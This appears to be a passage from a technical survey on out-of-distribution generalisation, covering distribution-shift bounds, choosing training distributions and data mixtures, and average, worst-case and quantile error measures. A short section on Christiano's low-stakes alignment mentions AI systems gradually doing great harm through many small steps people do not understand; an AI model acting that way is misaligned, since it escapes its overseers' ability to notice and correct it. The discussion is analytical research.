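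The sampling term reflects how poorly N samples represent a distribution over functions. For the Brownian sheet, a standard kind of random surface, it shrinks roughly like 1/√(log N), so halving it means increasing the number of samples from N to N⁴, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

L̄ is also a problem because the upper bound on a standard neural operator's Lipschitz constant is a product over its layers. If each layer can at most double the difference between two inputs, the bound for ten layers is 1,024. Lara Benitez and colleagues show that the bound stays finite at any depth for a modified neural operator that randomly skips layers, provided the probability of keeping a layer falls fast enough with depth.

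In experiments by Lara Benitez and colleagues, the modified network did better than the standard one on unfamiliar inputs. On one family of wave speeds, whose smoothness differed from the training data's and whose correlations varied with direction, the standard network had a relative error of 1.10 to 1.18, worse than predicting zero everywhere, while the modified one had an error of 0.41 to 0.56. The theorem is only one possible explanation. The modified network had 8.1 million parameters in its main layers against 1.5 million, and it was also about four times as accurate on familiar inputs. Its chance of keeping a layer fell only from 1 to 0.7, far more slowly than the theory requires. Benitez and colleagues say that their Lipschitz estimates are not tight and do not fully explain the results.

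### Estimating the distance

The Wasserstein distance also has to be estimated from samples, and in high dimensions the estimate is too large. Even two samples from the same distribution are some distance apart, because their points do not coincide. Chen and Xia note that with N samples in d dimensions, this excess shrinks only as N^(−1/d). In 20 dimensions, halving it takes about a million times as many samples.

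To correct for the excess distance caused by limited data, the training and test samples are each split in half. The distance between two halves of the same sample would be zero with unlimited data, so it measures only this excess. Subtracting the squares of these distances from the squared distances between training and test halves, then taking the square root, gives the corrected estimate. In simulations with 70-dimensional normal distributions, this estimate stayed close to the true distance.

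Chen and Xia also prove a bound that allows the target function to change. The only Lipschitz constants in its distance term are those of the model and the loss. The bound replaces Lip(f*) · W1 with their measure of concept shift, the average difference between outputs at matched training and test inputs. For x² on the two intervals, that difference is 2, while Lip(f*) · W1 is 4, so the limit on the mean absolute error drops from 5.06 to 3.06.

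The bound was tested on a competition to predict the temperature stability of enzymes, with 60 enzyme families for training and 120 others for testing. It stayed just above the actual errors and moved with them, which is remarkably tight for a result of this kind. But the output term, which accounted for much of the shift in this task, has to be estimated from labelled test data. The bound therefore couldn't have been computed in advance, and is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one. On PACS, a set of images in different artistic styles, the bound was looser but still moved with the error.

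### Bounds that do not stop at the distance

All the inequalities above add a term for the distance between training and test inputs, so no amount of training data can bring the bound below that term. *Into the danger zone* (2026) concludes that such bounds are meaningful only for small shifts. It instead uses a bound that multiplies the training error by a factor for the shift.

A product can be much better, for example when f* and f are both straight lines. Their difference is then also a straight line, and its mean squared value on [1,2] is at most 7 + √48, or about 13.9, times its mean squared value on [0,1]. So when the training error goes to zero, the error on [1,2] does too, although W1 is still 1. *Into the danger zone* proves results of this type for much richer classes of smooth functions and operators. For any test distribution within a region that depends on how smooth the target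 is, the error shrinks like a power of the number of training samples, though more slowly than the in-distribution error. These results need a stronger assumption than Lipschitz continuity. A Lipschitz target may change slope abruptly just outside the training region, so no bound that holds for all Lipschitz targets can guarantee that the error there will vanish.

*WaSP* (2026) also uses the W1 distance but divides it into stages, with a series of intermediate input distributions and a neural operator for each. Its bound accounts for error accumulating across stages, and improves exponentially if each operator remains accurate slightly beyond its own training inputs. Like Proposition 3.1, the bound takes the operators as given and does not establish whether training can make the error at each stage small enough.

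For differential equations, one can sometimes bound or predict the error without using a distance between inputs. *Scale-Consistent Learning for Partial Differential Equations* (2025) bounds the error on complicated inputs by the error on simple, nearly constant ones, plus the model's errors at the boundary and a measure of how inconsistent its predictions are with one another. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition*, split the error for a class of equations into the model's accuracy at each frequency and the weight of that frequency in the test inputs. In four controlled experiments, this split predicted the error under several kinds of shift, while overall error measures could be systematically misleading. A single distance omits this information about frequencies. In the tomography problem,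 two sets of test voltages can be equally far from the training voltages, yet a network may handle one well and fail on the other because the sets contain different frequencies.

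## Using linearity to choose the training data

A person who can look up f*(u) for any input u can train on any distribution ν. Guerra and colleagues ask which ν leads to the lowest average-case error. The problem has two levels:

- **Inner level:** for a given ν, find the model f_ν in the class with the lowest training error R(f, ν).
- **Outer level:** among all permitted ν, find the one with the lowest A_Q(f_ν).

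Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. It is awkward because comparing two training distributions seems to require training two models.

### With unlimited data, the test mixture is already optimal

If the inner fit has unlimited data, the problem needs no search. The supplement to *Learning where to learn* proves this in three steps:

1. Every f_ν belongs to the model class, so A_Q(f_ν) cannot be lower than the lowest average-case error in the class.
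2. By the mixture identity, A_Q(f) = R(f, ν_Q) for every model f.
3. Training on ν_Q minimises R(f, ν_Q) over the class, and so minimises A_Q(f) too. The test mixture therefore reaches the limit in step 1.

In the two-interval example, training on the mixture gives the line 21x/13 − 17/39, which has an average-case error of 0.0632. No other training distribution can produce a line with a lower average-case error.

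Other training distributions may do equally well. The line 21x/13 − 17/39 crosses the parabola at x ≈ 0.342 and x ≈ 1.273, so training on those two inputs alone gives the same line. If the class contains f*, training on any ν that covers the input space recovers f*.

Step 2 depends on linearity in Q. For the worst-case error, the counterpart of ν_Q is the least favourable mixture, which is much harder to find.

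### Why a limited budget changes the answer

With N training inputs, the fit minimises the error on those inputs instead of R(f, ν_Q), so step 3 fails. Suppose we can label only two inputs, so the fitted line passes through both points. Inputs at 0.342 and 1.273 give the best possible line. If the two inputs are instead drawn independently from the test mixture, the average-case error has a mean of 0.213, more than three times the error of the best line.

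The best two inputs depend on the target and would be different for x³, so in general one cannot find the best training inputs from Q alone.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression*, studied the effect of the budget in more realistic problems. Kernel regression predicts the output at u from a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs,

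f(u) = Σₙ βₙ κ(u, uₙ),

where the kernel κ measures similarity and the fit chooses the weights βₙ. They derived a formula for its expected error when training and test distributions differ. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully rigorous, but the formula agreed closely with their simulations.

One of their examples has inputs with 120 coordinates. A linear target depends on the first 60, and nearly all of its variation comes from the first 40. The test inputs vary in all 120 coordinates, but the training inputs may vary in only the first r. Without noise, and with almost no penalty on large weights, their formula for P ≤ r training examples reduces to

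relative error = (1 − P/r) · (share of the target in the first r coordinates) + (share outside them).

Once P reaches r, only the share outside remains.

| Coordinates that vary in training | Relative error, 40 examples | Relative error, 60 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 60 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 120, as in the test distribution | 0.67 | 0.50 |

With 40 examples, training on the test distribution is a very poor choice. Restricting the inputs to 40 coordinates works far better, but leaves a small error that more data cannot remove. It also requires knowing which coordinates matter.

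Canatar and colleagues also used gradient descent on their formula to choose a training distribution over images of handwritten 8s and 9s. The test distribution gave every image the same probability. With 30 training examples, a training distribution optimised for that number did better than one that gave every image equal probability, and it favoured images close to the centre of their class. But distributions optimised for small training sets could do worse than others when the training set was larger, so the best distribution depends on the number of examples.

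De Hoop, Kovachki and colleagues (2023) found in *Convergence Rates for Learning Linear Operators from Noisy Data* that rough training inputs can help in learning an operator. They assume that, in a known basis such as waves of increasing frequency, the operator multiplies the j-th component of its input by an unknown number l_j. If the training inputs contain little of component j, noise in the outputs makes l_j hard to estimate. Rougher inputs contain more of the high-frequency components, which makes the l_j for those components easier to estimate.

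Suppose the variance of component j falls like j^(−2α) in training and j^(−2α') in testing. A smaller exponent means rougher inputs. With a suitable choice of prior, the expected squared error shrinks at least as fast as

N^(−(α' + s)/(α + s + 1/2)),

where s describes how quickly the numbers l_j shrink. The result requires α' to be less than α + 1/2. Take α' = 2 and s = 0. Ten times as much data then divides the bound by 6.3 if the training inputs are as smooth as the test inputs, by 3.7 if they are smoother (α = 3), and by 9.0 if they are rougher (α = 1.6).

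The advantage of rough inputs disappears if one measures the error on the training distribution, because smoother inputs then make the test easier too. The theory also covers only linear operators with a known basis.

These two results favour opposite changes to the training data. The 120-coordinate example has too few training examples to learn everything, so it is better to concentrate on what matters most. The rates of de Hoop and colleagues apply to large numbers of noisy examples, where the neglected components eventually dominate the error. An algorithm that takes the target, the model class and the budget into account could in principle choose between the two changes.

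### Gradient descent on the training distribution

The first algorithm of Guerra and colleagues searches over a family of training distributions with adjustable parameters ϑ, such as the mean and covariance of a normal distribution. The model is a kernel regressor, and each round works as follows:

1. Draw N inputs from the current ν and look up their true outputs.
2. Fit the model f, with a small penalty on large weights. This takes one system of N linear equations.
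3. Solve a second linear system, the adjoint equation, for a function λ.
4. At each training input u, compute the product (f(u) − f*(u)) · λ(u).
5. Change ϑ so as to move probability towards inputs where the product is low and away from inputs where it is high.

The adjoint equation is

mean of κ(·, u) λ(u) over u from ν = mean over ν' from Q of { mean of κ(·, u') (f*(u') − f(u')) over u' from ν' }.

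The right-hand side adds up the model's errors on the test distributions, and solving for λ converts them into values at the training inputs. If we add a small probability ε at some input u and refit the model, the refitted model differs slightly from f, which changes the average-case error. The product in step 4 is useful because the adjoint equation uses it to give the size of that change directly. To first order, half of A_Q changes by ε · (f(u) − f*(u)) · λ(u).

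The model therefore does not need refitting for each possible change. A normal distribution in ten dimensions has 65 adjustable parameters, so changing them one at a time would take 65 extra fits per round. The adjoint method needs one additional solve, with the same matrix as the original fit.

The two-interval example shows the calculation in miniature. With κ(u, u') = 1 + uu', both f and λ are straight lines. If ν is uniform on [0,1], the fitted line is x − 1/6. The test interval [0,1] contributes nothing to λ, because the line is already the best one there. The interval [1,2] contributes 14u − 6. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1,

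λ(u) = 0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · (14u − 6) = 1.4u − 0.6.

At u = 2 the line is too low by 2.17 and λ is 2.2, so the product is −4.77. Moving a thousandth of the training probability to u = 2 should therefore lower A_Q by about 0.0095. Refitting the line after this move lowers A_Q by 0.0090.

Linearity in Q helps the algorithm because each test distribution contributes its own term to λ, and the weights only multiply these terms. If the two intervals become equally likely, λ becomes 7u − 3 without any new labels. If Q is too large to list, a random sample of test distributions gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side for a fixed model.

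The method can fail when the model fits its training data too well. The product in step 4 contains the training error f(u) − f*(u), so a perfect fit makes every product zero and stops the search, even if the model has large errors elsewhere. Guerra and colleagues avoid this with the penalty in step 2, and also suggest computing the products on held-out inputs.

### What goes wrong with a maximum

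For the worst-case error, the right-hand side of the adjoint equation would contain only the test distribution with the largest error. This works well while one distribution is clearly the worst, but several often tie for the largest error near the solution that minimizes the worst-case error.

The two intervals tie in this way at the line 2x − 2/3, the result of training on the uniform distribution on [0,2]. The interval [0,1] then contributes (1 − u)/4 to λ, and [1,2] contributes (u − 1)/4. These contributions are negatives of each other, so to first order any change in ν that reduces the error on one interval increases it on the other.

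With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the average still gives a definite direction, λ = 0.2(1 − u). If the search used the maximum instead, it would switch back and forth between the intervals, as the learner does in the DRO game when the adversary puts all the weight on the worse interval.

The gradual reweighting in group DRO is one way around this problem. At each round, λ would again be a weighted sum over test distributions, but the search would also have to find the weights.

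### Tests on known functions

Guerra and colleagues tested the algorithm on four kinds of target function, with a law Q over ten normal test distributions. They ran 1,000 rounds of the search, trained a final model on 1,024 labelled inputs from the resulting normal distribution, and repeated the final step ten times.

They compared it with several alternatives, including the test mixture and two coreset methods. A coreset method picks training inputs from a fixed pool, here 5,000 inputs from the test distributions, each time taking the input least similar to those already chosen. The plain version measures similarity using only the kernel, while the adaptive version also uses the weights of the model fitted so far. The errors below are relative, so a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1.

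| Target | Input variables | Optimised normal distribution | Test mixture | Plain coreset | Adaptive coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 (Sobol G) | 2 | 0.040 | 0.308 | 0.185 | 0.501 |
| g2 (Friedmann-1) | 5 | 0.169 | 0.372 | 0.247 | 0.538 |
| g2 (Friedmann-1) | 8 | 0.556 | 0.712 | 0.622 | 0.782 |
| g3 (Friedmann-2) | 4 | 0.276 | 0.471 | 0.295 | 0.793 |
| g3 (Friedmann-2) | 5 | 0.558 | 0.658 | 0.494 | 0.848 |
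| g4 (sum of kernels) | 10 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.098 | 0.013 |

The optimised distribution beat the test mixture in five of the six problems, which would be impossible with unlimited data. The largest gain was on g1 with two input variables. On g3 with four variables, the optimised distribution's lead over the plain coreset was no larger than the variation between runs. With five variables, the plain coreset did better, although the fifth variable has no effect on g3.

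On g4 the method did worse than both the mixture and the adaptive coreset. The target g4 is a sum of 1,000 copies of the kernel used for the regression, so the model class contains it. That may leave less to gain from choosing the training distribution to suit the target, though one problem is not enough to tell.

The search also needs labels. At 250 labels per round, 1,000 rounds use 250,000 labels, compared with 1,024 for the final model. Runs of 50 rounds use 12,500. Guerra and colleagues plot the error on g1 against the total number of function evaluations and describe the remaining gains as "more modest". The method therefore makes most sense when many later models can reuse one search, or when the search can use an approximation of f* that is easier to evaluate.

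They also tried laws with a single test distribution. Given enough training data, training on that distribution gave a lower error than training on the optimised one, as the infinite-data result suggests. With little data and a long search, the optimised distribution could give the lower error. Because each round of the search fits a model to 250 inputs, the search probably finds a distribution suited to about that many, much as the optimised digit distributions suited particular amounts of training data.

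The learned distributions were at least easy to interpret. The target g2 is quadratic in its third variable, and the search spread the training inputs widely along that variable, even though the test distributions were not widely spread along it. A method that uses only Q would have no basis for choosing this spread.

### Mixing existing sources of data

Many people who train models have no oracle for f* and must work with data they already have. A company training a language model, for instance, decides how much text to take from web pages, books and computer code. *MixMin* (Thudi, Rovers and colleagues, 2025) looks for the source weights that give the lowest loss on one target distribution. Since the average loss is linear in the target distribution, a weighted list of tasks can also serve as the target.

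This is another bilevel problem, but it becomes a single convex problem under three conditions:

- The loss is squared error or cross-entropy, the usual loss for models that predict probabilities.
- The model class contains the best possible predictor for every mixture of the sources.
- All the sources have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in their outputs. Text generation qualifies, because one can treat the whole text as an output with no input.

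The best predictor for a mixture then combines the best predictors for the separate sources in the same proportions. Suppose a word makes up 1% of one source, 5% of another and 2% of the target text. Weighting the sources by 0.75 and 0.25 matches the target, and one can find these weights from the two separate predictors without training a model on any mixture.

The third condition rules out covariate shift, the only kind of shift in Guerra and colleagues' setting. In that setting, the best predictor for every source equals f* wherever the source has data, so mixing the predictors would give no information about where to sample. The two methods therefore suit different problems.

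The second condition can hold approximately. If training on any mixture gives a model within ε of the best possible predictor, the chosen weights give a loss at most 2Cε above the lowest achievable loss, where C bounds how fast the loss changes as the predictor changes.

Thudi and colleagues train one small model per source and record its predictions on examples from the target. Starting from equal weights, they repeatedly raise the weights of sources whose predictions reduce the loss of the combined prediction. They then train the full model on data mixed according to the final weights. This method needs as many small models as there are sources, whereas a grid search over weights can need exponentially many.

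They tested the method on seven sources of text and four targets: three sets of multiple-choice questions and a collection of mathematical web pages. Finding the weights took 0.15% of the computation needed to train the final model, which had 410 million parameters. The model's loss on the targets was 1–5% lower than with the standard mixtures, and its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions improved in most cases.

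In a second test, they predicted the results of drug-screening experiments from data on other experiments. With few sources, the method did about as well as using all the data in its natural proportions. Its advantage grew as they added more sources.

The theorem does not fully explain these results. In the chemistry test, combining the small models' predictions with the chosen weights worked much worse than training a new model on the mixture. The small models must therefore have been far from the best possible predictors, yet the weights derived from them were still useful. Thudi and colleagues leave explaining this to future work.

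### An alternating algorithm for neural networks

The adjoint equation in the bilevel algorithm relies on a linear model class, in which the sum of two models is another model of the same kind. Neural networks of a fixed design do not have this property. For them, Guerra and colleagues minimise the upper bound in Corollary 3.2, which adds a distance term to the training error, instead of A_Q. They replace the network's Lipschitz constant with a fixed limit, so that the distance term no longer depends on the network, and alternate between two steps:

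1. Keep ν fixed and train the network on it. This reduces the training error and leaves the distance term unchanged.
2. Keep the network fixed and choose the ν that minimises the whole bound.

Neither step can raise the bound, and the bound cannot fall below zero, so it converges. This does not guarantee that ν converges or that the final bound is the lowest possible. A_Q may rise while the bound falls.

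The proof also assumes that both steps find exact minima, which nobody can ensure for a neural network. In two of the experiments, the group trained the network longer whenever the bound had not improved.

Step 2 has the side effect of moving ν towards inputs where the network is already accurate, because the training error in the bound is lowest there when the network is fixed. Only the distance term moves ν towards the test distributions.

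The line x − 1/6, for example, meets the parabola at x ≈ 0.211 and x ≈ 0.789. Without the distance term, step 2 would put all the training inputs at those two points. Refitting would return the same line, with zero training error and an average-case error still at 0.139. Active learning methods usually do the opposite and choose inputs where the model seems uncertain.

One version of the algorithm represents ν as a list of training inputs, called particles, and moves each one a little in step 2. Each particle moves under three influences:

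- It moves towards inputs where the current error is lower.
- It moves towards zero, because the constant in the bound grows with the size of the inputs.
- It moves towards the average of its destinations under the optimal transport plans, with one plan for each test distribution.

The last of these is a plain average over Q, so each test distribution again contributes a separate term. If the bound used the largest distance instead, it would depend only on the farthest test distribution, and which distribution is farthest could change from one step to the next.

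### Tests on physical problems

Guerra and colleagues applied the particle version to radiative transport, which describes how particles such as photons spread through a material that scatters them. The network had to predict the density of particles from the scattering strength at each point. The Knudsen number is the ratio of the typical distance between collisions to the size of the region. The experiment used three test distributions and 120 training inputs, and the errors below are averages over ten runs.

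| Knudsen number | Before the search | After the search | Training on the test mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.0865 | 0.0155 | 0.0162 |
| 2 | 0.0876 | 0.0129 | 0.0124 |
| 8 | 0.0909 | 0.0113 | 0.0116 |

At a Knudsen number of 8, the search reduced the error by 88%, but it started from a very poor point because all 120 initial inputs had almost the same uniform scattering strength. Training on the test mixture did equally well at all three Knudsen numbers, to within the uncertainty, and needed no search. The optimised inputs did better only with smaller training sets. The group also measured the error on the same test inputs that had guided the search, which may favour the optimised inputs.

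Two other experiments adjusted a single parameter of the training distribution:

- One network learned how the currents applied to the boundary of a body determine the voltages there. The law had 64 test distributions, and the search adjusted the frequency of the training currents. The average-case error fell over ten rounds, averaged over 80 runs.
- Another learned to predict steady flow through a porous material from the material's conductivity. With 20 test distributions, the error fell to about 4%.

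Neither experiment compared the search with training on the test mixture, which is the simplest alternative, so the results show only that the search improves on its starting point.

The last experiment used Burgers' equation, a model of steep waves in a fluid, with one test distribution. It compared the alternating algorithm with a coreset method and with query-by-committee, which chooses inputs where several networks disagree. The alternating algorithm matched both overall and did better with intermediate amounts of data.

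But the search hardly changed the training distribution, whose three parameters went from 3, 1.4 and 5 to 2.906, 1.456 and 5.005. Random inputs from the initial distribution might have done just as well, so the result is weak evidence that the search helped.

Neither the main text nor the supplement includes a model or a training distribution optimised for the worst case. The reported errors are averages over the test distributions, so the largest error could have risen in some experiments without appearing in the tables. The experiments compare ways of reducing the average-case error and provide no evidence that the average is a better goal than the maximum. A direct comparison would add a second search that minimises the largest error, using the same ten test distributions and the same number of labels, and report both measures for both searches.

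## What the average hides, and measures between the two

A low average-case error can hide a test distribution on which the model fails badly. If the interval [1,2] comes up once in a thousand draws, the line x − 1/6 has an average-case error of 0.0069, but its error on [1,2] is 1.34, nearly 200 times as large.

The average does limit how often such failures occur. Because squared errors are never negative, at most a fraction A_Q(f)/t of test distributions, weighted by Q, can have an error of t or more. An average of 0.0069 therefore means that errors of 1 or more occur in at most 0.69% of draws. But the average does little to limit the size of those errors, since an error of 69 on one draw in 10,000 would fit the same average.

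A model can fail on distributions that look ordinary. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* studied programs that learn by trial and error to find a goal in computer-generated 3D mazes. Such programs had reached human-level performance on average. When the researchers searched for difficult mazes instead of sampling them at random, they found some surprisingly simple ones in which the programs never reached the goal.

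The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that the space of possible inputs may be too large for a search to find every catastrophic behaviour.

### When errors can be corrected

A rare failure matters less if someone can make up for it afterwards. In *Low-stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of a system's decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Christiano writes about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, but the distinction applies to any model that its owners keep retraining.

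The formal version uses three quantities. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can cost, k the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining takes a decision into account, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is for the system's total loss, compared with an aligned system, to be at most of order

ρk√T.

The loss per decision is then of order ρk/√T. If we ignore constants and set ρ = 1 and k = 100, it is 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after a hundred million. Gradient descent achieves a bound of this kind when the loss is convex. Christiano expects something similar for neural networks but gives only heuristic reasons.

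The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Suppose again that [1,2] comes up once in a thousand draws. If each failure there costs a little money, the average is a sensible measure. But if a single failure destroys the equipment, there is a 63% chance of losing it within a thousand draws, and good results on the other draws do not restore it. Repeated use alone therefore does not make the average a safe guide.

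One reply is to average the damage instead of the squared error. If every test distribution with an error above 1 causes damage H, the expected damage is H times the probability of drawing such a distribution, which is still linear in Q. But it is hard to choose H for a disaster and to estimate a very small probability.

Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still gradually do great harm there if people did not understand the steps. The average error would show this harm only if the error on each decision reflected it.

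### Measured gaps

Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, measured how far average and worst-case training can differ. They trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The digits were coloured, and the relation between colour and class varied between environments, so the target changed as well as the inputs. Because some labels were deliberately wrong, a network that used only shape could be right at most 75% of the time.

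| Training method | Red always means 0–4 | Colour is uninformative | Red always means 5–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 96.1% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Group DRO | 54.1% | 64.5% | 75.5% |
| Best possible in each environment | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The network trained on average error evidently relied on colour, and it did worse than guessing when red indicated the opposite label. Group DRO gained 47 points in that environment and lost 42 in the first environment.

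If the three test environments are equally likely, group DRO also has the better average, 64.7% against 61.2%. Average training does better only if the first environment has a probability above about 38%, with the rest divided equally between the other two. Environments like the first were the majority in training. Part of the gap therefore comes from testing on a different distribution from the one used in training, which is a separate problem from averaging.

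*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the consistency of 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in families of four related questions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and across the variants in a family, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%.

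The stricter score is only an analogue of the worst-case error S. S is the highest error rate on any family, whereas the stricter score is the share of families that a model answers consistently. A stricter requirement also lowers the score of a model with no particular weakness. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

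Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. *Humanity's First Exam* contrasts its stricter score with the common practice of giving credit if a model succeeds at least once in several tries. By that standard, the five best models all scored 100%.

### Percentiles, tail means and power means

Several measures give more weight to large errors than the average does, without depending entirely on the single worst test distribution. Three of them use the errors R(f, ν') on test distributions drawn from Q:

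- **The α-quantile** is the smallest t for which R(f, ν') is at most t with probability at least α. With α = 0.95, it is the 95th percentile.
- **The mean of the worst share** is the average error over, say, the worst 5% of test distributions. In finance it is called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. Levy and colleagues used the same measure over individual training examples.
- **The power mean** of order q is (the mean of R(f, ν')^q)^(1/q). It equals the average when q = 1 and approaches the largest error as q grows.

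In the shifted-Gaussian example, where the error is m² + 1, the average is 2 and the power mean of order 2 is 2.45. The 95th percentile is 4.84, the mean of the worst 5% is 6.58, and the supremum is infinite.

A rare failure affects the measures differently. The table shows how they change for the line x − 1/6 as the interval [1,2] becomes more likely.

| Probability of [1,2] | Average | Power mean, q = 2 | Mean of worst 5% | 95th percentile | Largest error |
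|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 1% | 0.019 | 0.134 | 0.272 | 0.006 | 1.339 |
| 5% | 0.072 | 0.299 | 1.339 | 0.006 | 1.339 |
| 6% | 0.086 | 0.328 | 1.339 | 1.339 | 1.339 |

Only the average is linear in Q, but the power mean is the q-th root of a linear quantity, the mean of R^q. Taking the root does not change which model is best, so one can train on the mean of R^q and reweight the test distributions as easily as with the average.

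The mean of the worst share also has a useful formula. For a share s, it is the smallest value, over all numbers t, of

t + (mean of the amount by which R(f, ν') exceeds t) / s,

where errors below t count as zero excess. For any fixed t, this expression is linear in Q. An algorithm can thus minimise an ordinary average while adjusting one extra number.

The quantile has no such formula. In the table, it doesn't change until the probability of [1,2] passes 5%, then jumps to the maximum. It also depends only on how often errors exceed a level, so an error of 1,000 on [1,2] would give the same 95th percentile in the first three rows.

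None of the three measures satisfies the mixture identity, because each depends on which inputs come from the same test distribution. That dependence also makes them useful to someone who gets only one draw. The three laws with mixture N(0, 2) compared earlier all have an average of 2, but their power means of order 2 are 2, 2.45 and 3.46, with the highest for the law under which each test distribution is a single repeated input.

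### How the choice changes the best model

With weights of 0.9 on [0,1] and 0.1 on [1,2], minimising the mean of the worst half gives the line 1.79x − 0.52. Its errors on the two intervals are 0.060 and 0.154, between those of the average-optimal and worst-case lines. The power mean of order 2 gives almost the same line, 1.81x − 0.53. As the worst share being averaged shrinks from 100% to 20%, the best line moves gradually to the worst-case solution, 2x − 2/3, and stays there for any smaller share.

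At the 90th percentile, the best line is x − 1/6, the fit to [0,1] alone, because [1,2] has a probability of exactly 10% and its error does not count. At any higher percentile, the best line is 2x − 2/3. A tiny increase in α, or in the probability of [1,2], therefore moves the solution from the first line to the second. This jump would disappear with many test distributions whose errors vary smoothly, but a quantile would still allow arbitrarily large errors beyond the chosen level.

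### Which measures one can estimate

Suppose we draw 600 test distributions in the shifted-Gaussian example and measure the error on each one exactly. The approximate standard errors are as follows.

| Measure | True value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 0.06 |
| Power mean, q = 2 | 2.45 | 0.10 |
| 95th percentile | 4.84 | 0.30 |
| Mean of worst 5% | 6.58 | 0.45 |
| Largest error | infinite | none |

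The first four standard errors halve when the number of test distributions increases fourfold. To match the relative precision of the average, the percentile needs about 4.6 times as many draws and the mean of the worst 5% about 5.6 times as many. That is feasible in many problems, but 600 draws would usually contain at most one distribution from the worst 0.1%.

With a fixed number of labels, the best way to estimate the average was to label one input from each test distribution. Estimating a percentile takes more inputs from each distribution, enough to tell a high mean error from a high error on one unlucky input, because a single squared error is a poor estimate of the mean error on its distribution. The 95th percentile of the single squared errors is 7.68, while the 95th percentile of the mean errors is 4.84, and drawing more test distributions would not correct this.

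The percentile has the advantage that the largest error in a sample can give an upper limit on it, whatever the distribution of errors. For the 95th percentile, 59 draws are enough. The average and the mean of the worst 5% have no such limit unless one assumes something about the size of the errors. For example, if one test distribution in 10,000 had an error of 1,000, a small sample would probably miss it, yet it would raise the average from 2 to 2.1 and the mean of the worst 5% from 6.6 to about 8.6. The percentile would hardly change.

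High-order power means are much harder to estimate. In the Gaussian example, the power mean of order 10 is 8.03, but the mean of R¹⁰ depends mostly on extremely rare draws, so estimating it with a standard error no larger than the mean itself would take over 400,000 draws.

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, met this problem when they applied power means to classifiers. They averaged over random alterations of a single input, such as small changes to an image, instead of over test distributions. With plain sampling, most of the altered inputs have a low loss and contribute almost nothing when q is large. Their method draws harmful alterations more often:

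1. Choose a series of numbers t that rise evenly from 0 to q.
2. For each t, draw an alteration with probability proportional to its ordinary density multiplied by its loss to the power t.
3. Take the geometric mean of the losses on these alterations.

At t = 0 the draws are ordinary random alterations, and they become more damaging as t rises. The geometric mean approaches the correct power mean as the number of draws grows, and in the paper's experiments it was far more accurate than plain sampling. One could do the same with test distributions if one could vary them continuously and recompute the error each time. In the Gaussian example, that would mean searching over m.

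Evaluating a finished model this way is easier than training one, since every training step would need a long series of draws. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) makes this criticism and extends it to another compromise, the soft maximum,

(1/t) · log(mean of exp(t · loss)),

whose gradients become unstable in neural networks when t is large. It also objects that neither q nor t has a clear relation to the robustness of the resulting model. An engineer can explain what a 95th percentile means to a customer, which is hard to do for a power mean of order 10. In the Gaussian example, the soft maximum of the errors R is already infinite at t = 1/2.

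### Training for a quantile

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that a model should do well with high probability, instead of on average or in the worst case. They assume that training and test environments are independent draws from the same distribution Q, and look for the model with the lowest α-quantile of error across environments. With α = 1, this is the worst-case error, ignoring environments of probability zero. With α = 0.5, it is the median error, which can differ from the mean.

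The algorithm computes the model's error on each training environment, centers a small bell curve on each error, and adds the curves to estimate the distribution of errors. It then adjusts the model to lower the α-quantile of that estimate. Without the smoothing, the estimated distribution would end at the largest training error, as if no new environment could be harder.

A simpler version fits a single normal distribution to the errors. The quantile is then the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple grows without limit as α approaches 1. High values of α therefore favour models whose errors are nearly equal across environments.

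A version of the coloured-digit task shows why this can help. A red digit was in the range 0–4 with probability 80% in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 27.9% test accuracy and group DRO 29.0%. Group DRO did badly because colour predicted the digit group well in both training environments, so no mixture of them penalised its use. Quantile training reached 71.4%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on grey digits, but only when the network had first had ordinary training. It reached 53.4% from a random start.

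The main test used photographs of 182 animal species taken by automatic cameras in the wild. Each camera was an environment, with 243 for training and 48 others for testing. The table gives the average loss over the test cameras and several points of its distribution.

| Training method | Average | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 4.99 | 5.25 |
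| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.29 | 5.54 |
| Quantile, α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.04 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.11 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 3.55 |

Group DRO trains for the largest error, but doing well on the worst training camera did not carry over to new cameras, where its largest error was higher than that of ordinary training. Quantile training reduced the 90th-percentile error by a third with α = 0.90, and the largest error by about a third with α = 0.99.

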